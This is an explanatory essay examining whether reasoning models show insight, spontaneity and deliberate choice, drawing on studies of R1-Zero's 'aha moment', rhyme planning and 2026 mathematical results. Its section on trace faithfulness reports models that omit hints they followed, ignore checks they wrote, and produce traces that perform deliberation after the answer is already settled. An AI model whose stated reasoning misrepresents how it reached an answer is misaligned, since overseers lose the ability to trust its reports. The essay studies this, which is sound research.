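DeepSeek started from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and trained it with reinforcement learning on problems in maths, coding and logic. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program rewarded each answer for being correct and for following a format, which required the reasoning to come before the final answer and between two markers. The training then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

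Advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, all follow the format, and a correct answer earns 1 extra point, then each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The model therefore becomes more likely to write answers like the correct ones. Nobody gave R1-Zero examples of self-correction or rewarded it for checking its work. Its accuracy on the AIME, a maths competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

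DeepSeek also used "aha moment" for a change during training. Reflective words such as "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek inferred that the right incentives had been enough for the model to develop advanced problem-solving strategies by itself. But DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer at step 8,200, and the answers became much longer, which may explain some of the extra "waits".

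### Four meanings of "aha"

"Aha" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is not necessarily evidence for the others.

| Meaning | Measure in models | Closest measure in people |
|---|---|---|
| A phrase such as "wait" or "aha" | Counting phrases in traces | Recording what people say as they think aloud |
| An abrupt change of strategy | Labelling changes of method in traces, or tracking accuracy during training | Tracking changes of method or accuracy from trial to trial |
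| An abrupt rise in the probability of the right answer | Restarting the model from successive points in its trace | Warmth ratings |
| A felt experience | None | Aha ratings |

A model's probability of success is only roughly comparable to human warmth ratings, because people rate their own warmth, while researchers calculate the model's probability from what it goes on to write. Stopping people at random moments and making them guess the answer would be a closer match.

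Researchers have not measured felt experience in models. R1-Zero wrote the words "aha moment", but a model trained on human writing could produce them whether or not it experienced anything.

### Where the phrases come from

DeepSeek-V3-Base produced "aha" phrases before any reinforcement learning. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave it 500 competition maths questions, and its answers included "Aha! I can use this" and "Wait, I'm overthinking." The team counted an answer as self-reflective only if it contained a phrase from a short list and a second language model also judged it to be reflective, because either method alone made mistakes. "Check again", for instance, may only mean trying the next number. R1-Zero's answers were self-reflective more often than the base model's, so the training probably strengthened an existing tendency.

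Liu and colleagues also found a reason answers might get longer without the reasoning improving. DeepSeek's training formula divides the reward or penalty for an answer by its length. A penalty of 1 is therefore 0.01 per word for a wrong answer of 100 words, but only 0.001 per word for one of 1,000 words, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, looked for the origin of "wait" in models whose developers had released versions from different stages of training. They examined 18 cases in which reinforcement learning began from a base model that rarely used the word. Accuracy on a maths test rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the 18 cases "wait" remained almost absent. One model's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, but it wrote the word only 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens (words or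 parts of words).

The word "wait" usually came from training data. In the model OLMo-3, its frequency rose from 0.04 to 4.03 uses per 1,000 tokens during a training stage whose data included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning then made it about 2.5 times as frequent in one version of the model. These comparisons show at which stage the word became common, but not which texts the model learned it from.

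A model can also correct itself without using phrases that suggest insight. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's training in which the model learned complex self-correction but never wrote anything like "that's an aha moment".

Still, "wait" has some connection to actual errors. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 the beginnings of solutions, some correct and some with an arithmetic error added. Reinforcement learning raised the share of cases with an error in which the model wrote "wait" within two sentences from 47.1% to 73.7%. In cases without an error, the share also rose, from 19.9% to 25.4%. If one step in ten contained an error, only about a quarter of the trained model's "waits" would follow one.

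### Whether changes of strategy help

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, examined more than a million traces from three small models that they had trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning as R1-Zero. They saved versions of each model, called checkpoints, every 50 steps and tested 10 or 20 of them per run. The tasks were maths problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to free a car.

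The study defined a shift as a point where the reasoning model abandons one strategy for a qualitatively different one. A program looked for cues such as "wait" and "actually", and GPT-4o then judged whether the strategy had changed. This method misses changes the reasoning model makes without such a cue.

About 6.3% of all traces contained a shift.

| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
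|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, maths | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, maths | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

For the smallest model, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro report an overall accuracy of 2.57% with a shift and 16.44% without. This comparison is misleading because about 83% of the shifts came from Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved. When the tasks are analysed separately, shifts were associated with lower accuracy in maths and higher accuracy in crosswords, although the crossword difference was not significant after adjusting for the problem and the temperature.

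Even the maths results don't show that shifts do harm. A model may be more likely to change strategy when its first attempt is already going badly, so shifts could be associated with wrong answers without causing them. Adjusting for the difficulty of the problem doesn't rule this out, because two attempts at the same problem can go differently.

The researchers also set a stricter standard for an "Aha!" moment. Earlier checkpoints must have consistently failed the problem and rarely shifted strategy on it, and at the current checkpoint, traces with a shift must be correct more often than traces in general. Only 1.79% of samples met this standard. The definition mixes two timescales, since the model has to improve during training and also change direction within a single trace, while human insight requires only the change of direction.

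Inducing a shift gives better evidence about cause and effect. After each answer, the researchers asked the same model again, adding an instruction that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy in maths rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with 50,574 answers changing from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. The gains were larger when the model had been most uncertain, with its probability spread over many possible next words. Crossword accuracy rose by only 0.45 points, and Rush Hour accuracy barely changed.

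Reconsidering can help, at least in maths. But the researchers decided when the model should reconsider, so the improvement isn't evidence of spontaneity. Giving the model a second attempt with a neutral instruction would separate the effect of the word "wait" from the effect of having another try.

Results from R1-Zero itself are mixed. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each question in a set and compared those with and without self-reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate.

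### Picture puzzles and the models of 2026

Newer models do benefit from revising their answers. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, on 400 rebus puzzles. These represent a phrase through pictures or the arrangement of words. For example, "stand" written above "I" means "I understand".

The researchers compared the first answer in each trace with the final one, which partly avoids the problem of models shifting more often when they are doing badly. All eleven models were more accurate in their final answers than in their first. Qwen 3.8 Max, the most accurate overall, corrected 22.8% of its initial errors and changed 5.9% of its initially correct answers to wrong ones, raising its accuracy from 50.0% to 58.4%.

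Models also found better ideas and then dropped them. Guo and colleagues scored each stage of a trace on whether the answer was right, whether the model had found the necessary clues, and whether the clues fitted the answer. Depending on the model, 7.7% to 60.2% of the improvements that appeared during a revision were lost in later reasoning. In a typical Aha moment, by contrast, a person feels certain of the answer as soon as they think of it.

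Removing the earlier reasoning after a model had noticed a conflict made it less likely to stick with a wrong answer, but only modestly increased the number of correct answers. This is similar to how one explanation of incubation says breaks work, by helping people forget an approach that isn't working.

Kimi K3's reasoning traces averaged about 19,200 characters per puzzle, but GPT-5.6 Sol's averaged only 105, about one sentence, so Guo and colleagues could hardly see how GPT-5.6 Sol reached its answers. Labels from a model judge may also show a false trend. Kou and colleagues had human experts label sentences from OLMo-3, and the share labelled as containing a revision rose from 1.3% to 15.9% during reinforcement learning. On the same sentences, labels from one of two model judges showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%.

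### Abrupt switches in very small networks

A change of strategy can be abrupt even when the learning behind it is gradual. *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks* (Löwe, Touzo et al., 2023) compared 99 people with 99 networks on the same task. On each trial, people saw a cloud of moving dots and pressed one of two keys. They learned from feedback that the dots' direction determined the correct key, but on some trials the movement was very hard to see. Partway through, the dots' colour also began to predict the correct key. People weren't told this, but anyone who noticed could use the colour to get the hard trials right.

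Each network had just two inputs, one for motion and one for colour:

Output = sign of (motion gate × motion weight × motion + colour gate × colour weight × colour + noise)

The weight stores what the network has learned about an input, and the gate controls how much the input affects the decision. Two features of the training were essential.

One was regularisation, a penalty for large values. Löwe and colleagues applied it only to the gates, in a form that pushes the gate for a useless input almost to zero. So the gate for colour stayed nearly closed while colour was irrelevant.

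The other was random noise, which the researchers added every time the network adjusted its weights and gates. In some networks, the noise happened to produce a large colour weight. If the weight is 1.2 and the gate is 0, colour contributes 1.2 × 0 = 0 to the decision, so the network's answers did not reveal the weight. Löwe and colleagues call this "silent knowledge". Once colour became useful, the gate began to open. The weight and the gate each speed up the other's growth, so performance could improve abruptly after a long delay.

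The researchers counted a switch as abrupt if it was steeper than any change in a control group for whom colour never became useful. Of the 99 people, 49 switched abruptly, after an average of 130 trials. Of the 99 networks, 46 did so, after an average of 175 trials. In a later questionnaire, 39 of the 49 people said that they had used colour. Löwe and colleagues make no claim about what the networks experienced.

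The similar totals depend on the settings, so they are not strong evidence that people learn in the same way. No network switched abruptly without noise in the updates, and all of them did with enough noise. Stronger regularisation made abrupt switches rarer and later. A more complex network switched abruptly in only 18.2% of runs. The experiment does show that a sudden change in behaviour doesn't require a special insight mechanism, which supports the view that human insight could come from ordinary processes that people don't notice.

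The comparison with R1-Zero's algebra is looser, because the networks switched while learning from hundreds of trials with feedback, whereas R1-Zero changed direction within a single solution, when its weights were fixed.

### Sudden rises in the probability of an answer

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step in a trace changes the result. They cut the trace off after a step, let the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached the same final answer as in the original trace. The effect of a step is the difference it makes to this probability:

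Effect of a step = probability after the step − probability before it

In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error, and from the text alone the two remarks look equally important. After the first, which was about the setup of the problem, the probability of reaching its final answer, which was correct, did not change. Later it questioned the coordinates of one point and found a sign error, and the probability jumped from about 52% to 94%. With 50 continuations, the sampling error at 52% is about 7 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the jump.

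Such jumps were not the main reason for correct answers. When the small model Qwen3-1.7B used its thinking mode, at the first step 61% of its responses were already more likely than not to end correctly, compared with 24% when the mode was off. Abrupt rises also led to wrong answers, just as people can have false insights. In thinking mode, the model reached 24% of its wrong answers through an abrupt rise, in which a single step accounted for at least half of the increase, and 59% through a gradual one.

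A model's growing confidence is also a poor guide to whether its answer is right. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports that when a model answered questions about images, the probability it gave to its eventual answer rose at a similar rate whether that answer was right or wrong.

### Whether a trace shows the computation

Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. One test puts a hint in the question, such as "an expert thinks the answer is B", and checks whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. Du and colleagues cite two such studies in which models often didn't mention the hint. Researchers can also tamper with the trace. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If an inserted mistake doesn't change the answer, the model probably wasn't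 relying on that step. The same paper cites evidence that reasoning models are more faithful than other models, though the test used only one kind of hint.

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) examines cases in which a model wrote out a check of its work, then ignored it and gave a wrong answer.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small programs that predict a model's final answer from its internal activity, for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On fairly easy general-knowledge questions, the probes could often identify the answer near the start of the reasoning trace, well before another language model could find it by reading the trace. The rest of the trace read like deliberation, but the model had in effect already settled on an answer. On difficult science questions, the probes and the language model reading the trace improved at about the same rate,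 which suggests that the written reasoning helped the model reach its answer.

Backtracking and apparent realisations occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probes detected a large change in the model's confidence, but results were inconsistent on whether they happened at the same moment as that change. An "aha" in a trace is therefore some evidence that the model was unsure about the question, but it doesn't reliably mark when the answer changed.

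Human reports have similar gaps. Nasvytis and Fan (2026), in *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving*, asked 189 people to think aloud while solving matchstick puzzles. When several puzzles shared a trick, people improved faster and more often named the type of problem. They could describe the insight once they had it, but seemed to have trouble describing what led up to it.

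### Why temperature doesn't supply spontaneity

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and a program then draws one at random. The temperature T changes the odds:

New probability ∝ (original probability)^(1/T)

Suppose a model gives "apple" a probability of 0.8 and "cake" 0.2. At a temperature of 2, these become about 0.67 and 0.33, and at 0.5 they become about 0.94 and 0.06. "Apple" remains more likely at any temperature, and its probability approaches 1 as the temperature approaches zero.

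A higher temperature makes the output less predictable, which is part of spontaneity. But spontaneity also requires some independence from the maker's existing knowledge and methods. Raising the temperature flattens the odds of the possible next words without changing their ranking, and it does so by the same rule at every step, whether or not the model is stuck. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024) found that higher temperatures made stories only slightly more novel and less coherent. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) reports that novelty, defined to include quality, rose with temperature at first and then fell as the writing got worse.

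A random word could still start a useful line of thought by coincidence, like the snake in Kekulé's dream. The model would then have to recognise the word's value and build on it, and temperature doesn't help with that. More randomness also doesn't consistently produce more changes of strategy. In d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's maths traces, 2.2% contained a shift at the highest temperature, compared with 2.6% across all four temperatures. For crosswords, the figures were 2.4% at the highest temperature and 1.2% across all four.

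Researchers could adapt the orchard-picture test of spontaneity for models by putting a story before each of a set of word puzzles that the model usually fails. For a randomly chosen half of the puzzles, the story would incidentally involve the answer. With the temperature at zero, a higher success rate on those puzzles would have to come from the stories rather than random sampling. They could then restart the model from successive points in its trace to see whether the answer became likely gradually or all at once.

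## Planned rhymes and counted choices: deliberate decisions in people and models

Ismayilzada and colleagues supported their claim about deliberate decisions by citing *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (2024), a *New Yorker* essay by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. A deliberate decision is a choice that someone makes during the creative process by weighing options against a goal. The essay reports no experiments, but researchers can test parts of its argument.

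### Counting choices

Chiang proposes that art results from making a lot of choices. A writer chooses almost every word, so a 10,000-word story contains roughly 10,000 choices. Someone who gives a program a 100-word prompt has made about 100, and the program has to supply the rest. It can average the choices of other writers, which makes the story bland, or imitate one writer, which makes it derivative.

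The count is only a rough guide, as he acknowledges. For example, a writer who has typed "once upon a" hardly chooses "time". He also counts unconscious choices, which are not deliberate in the sense used here. So even if a story contains 10,000 choices, the essay doesn't support the survey's claim that people decide deliberately at each step.

One objection is that selecting and revising are choices too, and Chiang largely accepts this. The film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images with DALL-E 2, repeatedly revising the prompts and the pictures, to produce twenty for an exhibition. Chiang says that someone who works like this can deserve to be called an artist, but that companies design their products for people who want images with little effort.

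Choosing one image from 5,000 takes log₂ 5,000, or about 12.3 bits. If a writer picks each word from 1,000 equally likely candidates, each word takes about 10 bits. By this measure, selecting a finished image specifies little more than choosing one word, so most of Miller's control must have come from the revisions. But bits don't measure importance, and one good choice can turn a bad picture into a good one.

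Critics have also attacked the definition and the conclusion. Boucher, in *Yes, AI makes "Art"*, calls the definition vague. Oliver (2024), in *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, agrees that AI was writing poor poetry but doesn't think the technology rules out good art. Oliver still finds it mysterious that models that do well at other things made such slow progress in the arts. Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, considers AI art real but not revolutionary.

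A more basic objection is that the model may make choices of its own. If it does, a short prompt shows only that the user made few of the decisions, like a client commissioning a portrait.

### The Copyright Office's answer

In January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded that AI output can receive copyright protection only where a human author has determined enough of its expressive elements. Creatively arranging or modifying the output can be enough, but merely providing prompts is not (U.S. Copyright Office, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2025).

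HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI* (2025) quotes the Office's reasoning that prompts convey ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, and that users don't control how the system turns those ideas into an output. The Office tested this by prompting a system for a picture of a cat. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the prompt didn't specify details such as the cat's breed, size, pose and expression, and the system added a human hand that didn't belong there. The Office also rejected the argument that repeatedly refining a prompt makes the user an author.

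This is close to Chiang's view of users, but the Office limited its conclusion about prompts to the technology generally available at the time. The artist Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The Office refused to register the picture, and Allen is challenging its approach in court. The case was still open in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

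FKKS's *Copyrighting AI and Art* summarises the arguments. Allen points out that photographers get copyright even when chance affects the picture. The government replies that Allen gave ideas to a system that then made its own expressive choices. This reply may be adequate for copyright law, where the only question is whether a person determined the details. But it doesn't show that the system decided anything, since a die also determines a number without making a decision.

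### A rhyme chosen in advance

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, can still decide how a line will end before it gets there. They asked it to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

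The researchers expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line without an ending in mind and then looking for a last word that rhymed and made sense. To test this, they had to interpret the model's internal activity, which is difficult because a single artificial neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. They trained a substitute for part of the network, using 30 million "features" that often correspond to one recognisable concept, such as the word "rabbit". They then traced which features had raised the probability of "rabbit" at the end of the line.

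Some of the most important features were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The end of "grab it" activated features for rhyming sounds, and these activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features also made the model more likely to write "like", which leads into a comparison, so the planned ending affected the middle of the line.

A feature can be active without influencing anything, so the researchers changed the features and observed the effect. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the wording that led up to it. When they suppressed the rhyming feature instead, the last word was "jaguar", according to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*. Inserting a feature for an unrelated word, such as "green", also had an effect, but only at the line break.

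Lindsey and colleagues then inserted "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. For example, the model normally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Illuminating the peaceful night", but wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" when "green" was inserted.

The 70% figure measures how often an imposed plan controlled the line, not how often the model planned on its own. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. They also say their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples come from these successes.

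The "green" line also fails as part of a couplet because "green" doesn't rhyme with "light". A poet who weighed the word against the goal of writing a couplet would have dropped it, but the model wrote a sensible line that ended with it. The researchers forced the word on the model, so this may be weak evidence of its normal behaviour, but the experiment shows that a plan can guide a line without the model successfully checking whether the plan is any good.

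### How far ahead other models plan

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the test on the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They used a tool that translates internal activity into English and back again. At the line break, the English translation mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted the edited text back into activity, and used the difference to steer the model. The model then wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

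The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. The team also reused the couplet Anthropic had published in March 2025. If Opus 4.6 saw it during training, some of what looked like planning may have been recall.

Other researchers have studied models that anyone can download. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 of them, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They distinguish forward planning, in which a model represents a later word in advance, from backward planning, in which this representation shapes the words that lead up to it. To change the planned rhyme, they added a list of numbers to the model's activity at the end of the first line:

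Steering vector = 1.5 × (average activity for the new rhyme − average activity for the old rhyme)

After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", one model normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words that rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Most of the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed without steering.

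In most models, though, steering worked only on the last word of the first line. Altering the model's representation of that word is rather like giving it a different word to rhyme with, so this doesn't show that the model had already chosen an ending. Maar and colleagues got better evidence from a test in which they removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model supply the missing word. Only the rest of the second line could now indicate the rhyme, yet every model chose a word with the right rhyme more often than chance.

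Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard for planning, requiring that a model's representation of a later word cause the model to write both that word and a context that suits the word. They tested Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word, "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model usually got "an" right, and suppressing its features for the planned word made it less accurate. The smallest models always wrote "a".

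The same models did little backward planning in couplets. Hanna and Ameisen steered them towards a new rhyme, removed the last word from each resulting line, and checked whether these lines made the new rhyme easier to reach than lines written for the original rhyme did. The steered lines made almost no difference. The larger models often had a rhyming sound ready in advance but didn't build the line towards it.

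Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, explain why finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. In the largest models of three families, a simple program could predict the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced this activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. In Qwen3-32B and the larger Llama-3.1-70B, it almost never did. Those two models relied on the last word of the first line throughout, including when they produced the rhyme at the end of the second.

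Whether researchers find planning therefore depends on the model and on how strictly they define it. The "rabbit" couplet is one of the clearest examples, but models may not produce every rhyme this way.

### From a planned word to a reason for writing

These experiments undermine the argument by Ismayilzada and colleagues that training a model to produce likely text leaves no room for intentional action. People plan, and they wrote most of the text that models learn to predict. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, one of Anthropic's researchers gives the example of answering "What do you call someone who studies the stars?" with "An astronomer". To predict "An", the model has to work out that the word after it starts with a vowel. Training a model to predict the next word can therefore reward it for looking further ahead.

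The planned rhyme is some evidence that Haiku chose the means to an end, which is one part of agency. It is weaker evidence of a deliberate decision, because nobody has shown that Haiku compared a line about a rabbit with a line about a habit and judged one better. The "rabbit" features may simply have been stronger than the "habit" features.

The plan explains why the line contains "like", but it doesn't give the model a reason to write the poem, which exists because a researcher asked for it. Chiang argues that using language requires an intention to communicate, and that ChatGPT has no such intention because it has no feelings or desires. He asserts this without testing it, and whether intentions require feelings is as contested as whether they require consciousness.

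We could test the narrower claim that the model is trying to convey something. A poet who wants to say that the night is peaceful, and learns that "night" is not allowed, will look for another way to say so. With "green" inserted, Haiku kept the outdoor scene but lost the peacefulness. One line is too little evidence, but researchers could give a model a message, block its planned ending in a few hundred poems, and have readers judge how often the poems still conveyed the message. They could then repeat the test without supplying a message. If the model kept returning to a point that nobody had given it, it would be closer to having a reason of its own.

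### Persistent and flexible lists

A rhyme involves planning over a single line. Nath, Dayan and Stevenson (2024), in *Characterising the Creative Process in Humans and Large Language Models*, examined longer sequences by tracking how people and models move from one answer to the next in the Alternative Uses Task. In their study, 220 students listed uses for a brick and a paperclip, with ten minutes per object. Eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Llama 3 70B, listed uses for the same objects at eleven temperatures.

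A program sorted the answers into categories by meaning, with 26 categories for the brick. It recorded a jump when an answer fell into a different category from the previous answer and also differed enough from it in meaning. Suppose someone suggests using a brick to break a window, break a lock, crack nuts, build a doll's house and exercise. If the first three uses count as breaking things, the program records jumps at the doll's house and the exercise.

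The researchers used the first 18 answers from each person and sorted the patterns of jumps into three groups. Persistent people stayed with one kind of use for longer and made 7 to 12 jumps. Flexible people made at least 15, and a mixed group mostly fell in between. On the brick task, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 were mostly flexible, while Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were mostly persistent. On the paperclip task, Llama 3 and Gemini became flexible. Changing the temperature made no significant difference to the number of jumps for either object.

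The contrast between mixed humans and one-sided models is overstated because the human lists come from many people, while all the lists from one model come from the same system. It would be fairer to compare a model with one person who takes the test repeatedly. People's jump counts for the brick and the paperclip correlated at 0.42, compared with 0.22 for models, so individual people had the more consistent style. As a group, the models did not differ significantly from people in how often they jumped.

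People and models differed more clearly in how flexibility related to originality. Persistent and flexible people had similarly original ideas, while models' flexible lists were more original than their persistent ones. Nath and colleagues did not score usefulness, and they note that a silly answer, such as using a brick as a ribbon, can get a high originality score.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. *Putting GPT-3's Creativity to the (Alternative Uses) Test* (2022) had already examined whether GPT-3 answered persistently or flexibly, but no published study seems to have repeated the jump coding on 2026 models. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) compares 481 lists from 241 people with the same number from GPT-5-mini, but treats each list as a whole instead of following the order of the answers.

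A repeat of the study would also have to account for reasoning models, which can collect and rearrange ideas before writing the list. The order of the final answers might then reflect how the model organized its ideas more than how it searched for them. Coding the jumps between ideas in the reasoning trace would help, to the extent that the trace reflects how the model found those ideas. Even then, a jump wouldn't show whether the person or model had decided to try something else or had just run out of ideas of the same kind.

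### What a record of decisions would contain

To compare decisions in people and models, researchers would need to record the options each considered, the criteria each used, and what each rejected and revised. The table shows how researchers could do this for a couplet, and how much of the record exists for the model Haiku.

| | Person | Language model | Haiku's "rabbit" line |
|---|---|---|---|
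| **Options** | Words spoken while thinking aloud | Features for candidate words | "Rabbit" and "habit" |
| **Criteria** | Reasons given at the time | Features that strengthen or weaken a candidate | Rhyme, at least |
| **Rejections** | Words tried and dropped | Candidates that lose out, or discarded drafts | "Habit", for unknown reasons |
| **Revisions** | Keystrokes and crossings-out | Changes between drafts | None, as it wrote the line once |

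Rejections are often the easiest part to collect but the hardest to interpret. If Miller kept all 100,000 images, we could see almost everything he rejected, but not why. Asking him would help, but both people and models can invent reasons afterwards. Researchers should therefore test a stated reason by changing the task. If a writer claims to have chosen "rabbit" because it suited the carrot, replacing the carrot with a coin should make "rabbit" a less likely choice.

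Researchers could also tell some writers that "rabbit" is banned before they start the second line, and tell others only after they have written "His hunger was like a starving". If people plan the ending, those who learn late should pause for longer and change more of the line. A model could take the same test with permission to edit its draft. A writer who reworks the line to end in "habit" has changed the wording to keep the rhyme, while adding "jaguar" to the existing line completes the sentence without the rhyme.

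## Mathematical discoveries of 2026: applying all five dimensions

A computer can check whether a mathematical proof is correct, whereas only readers can say whether a couplet conveys a peaceful night. In 2026, AI models disproved two well-known conjectures, statements that nobody had proved or disproved. Mathematicians checked both results and wrote about what they had expected and how the models might have reached them. This gives us evidence on all five dimensions, though much less on agency and spontaneity.

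### Points one unit apart

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) gives two simple arrangements in its announcement of the new result. A row of points spaced one unit apart has n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing has about 2n. With nine points, the row has 8 pairs and a three-by-three grid has 12.

Shrinking the grid makes more pairs. Each point away from the edges has four neighbours at distance 1 but eight at distance √5, because 5 = 1² + 2². If we shrink the grid until √5 becomes the unit, there are about 4n pairs. Starting from √65 gives about 8n, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². By choosing larger distances as the grid grew, Erdős got this many pairs:

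n^(1 + C / log log n)

where C is a constant. As n increases, log log n slowly grows without limit, so the exponent falls towards 1. Erdős conjectured that the exponent must fall towards 1 for every arrangement.

An internal OpenAI model proved that, for infinitely many values of n, n points can be arranged so that at least n^(1 + δ) pairs are exactly 1 apart, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The model's proof gave no value for δ, but Will Sawin showed in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) that δ can be 0.014. The extra factor of n^0.014 matters only for enormous arrangements, since it doesn't reach 2 until n is about 3 × 10²¹.

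The proof starts from grid points treated as numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Among these numbers, 5 factors into (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, a step of 0.6 across and 0.8 up, which is exactly one unit long. Erdős's method in effect gets more such steps by using more prime numbers. The new proof keeps the primes fixed and moves to increasingly large number systems, called number fields, in which the same primes split into more factors.

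Nine mathematicians checked the argument and simplified it. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives their version of the proof, followed by a comment from each of them. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line version in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The Lean version assumes only two earlier published results without proving them.

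### A map that sends three points to one

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another by adding, subtracting and multiplying. The map (x, y) → (x, y + x²) turns (3, 1) into (3, 10), and we can reverse it by subtracting x² from the second number. We can't reverse (x, y) → (x², y), because x = 3 and x = −3 both give 9.

The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point. It is 1 everywhere for the first map and 2x for the second. If the determinant is never zero, points very close together always have different outputs. The conjecture was about polynomial maps whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. It said that such a map never sends two different points to the same place, however far apart they are, and that another polynomial map can reverse it.

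On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the model Claude Fable 5. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from the very casual post on X. The map has three variables and a determinant of −2 everywhere, yet it sends all three of these points to (−1/4, 0, 0):

(0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2)

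We can check part of this by hand. The third number in the output, 2x − 3x²y − x³z, is 0 at all three points, since x is 0 at the first, and the second and third give 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 and −2 − 4.5 + 6.5. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, but remains open in two.

In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with the proof checker Isabelle. Others published Lean versions on the day of the announcement.

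### Novelty and usefulness

Both results were new to everyone, so they were also new to the models. The blog post *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) gives a little more evidence of this for the Jacobian map. A couple of days after the announcement, the blogger asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before someone found a counterexample, and Claude replied that nobody had found one. This suggests that that model's training data contained no counterexample, although Alpöge may have used a different model.

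The unit distance proof looks newer as a whole than in its parts. Number theorists had studied the necessary sequences of fields since the 1960s, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had already built sequences with stronger properties than the proof needs. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". But nobody had used these tools to place points in a plane, and the best known arrangement had hardly improved in 80 years.

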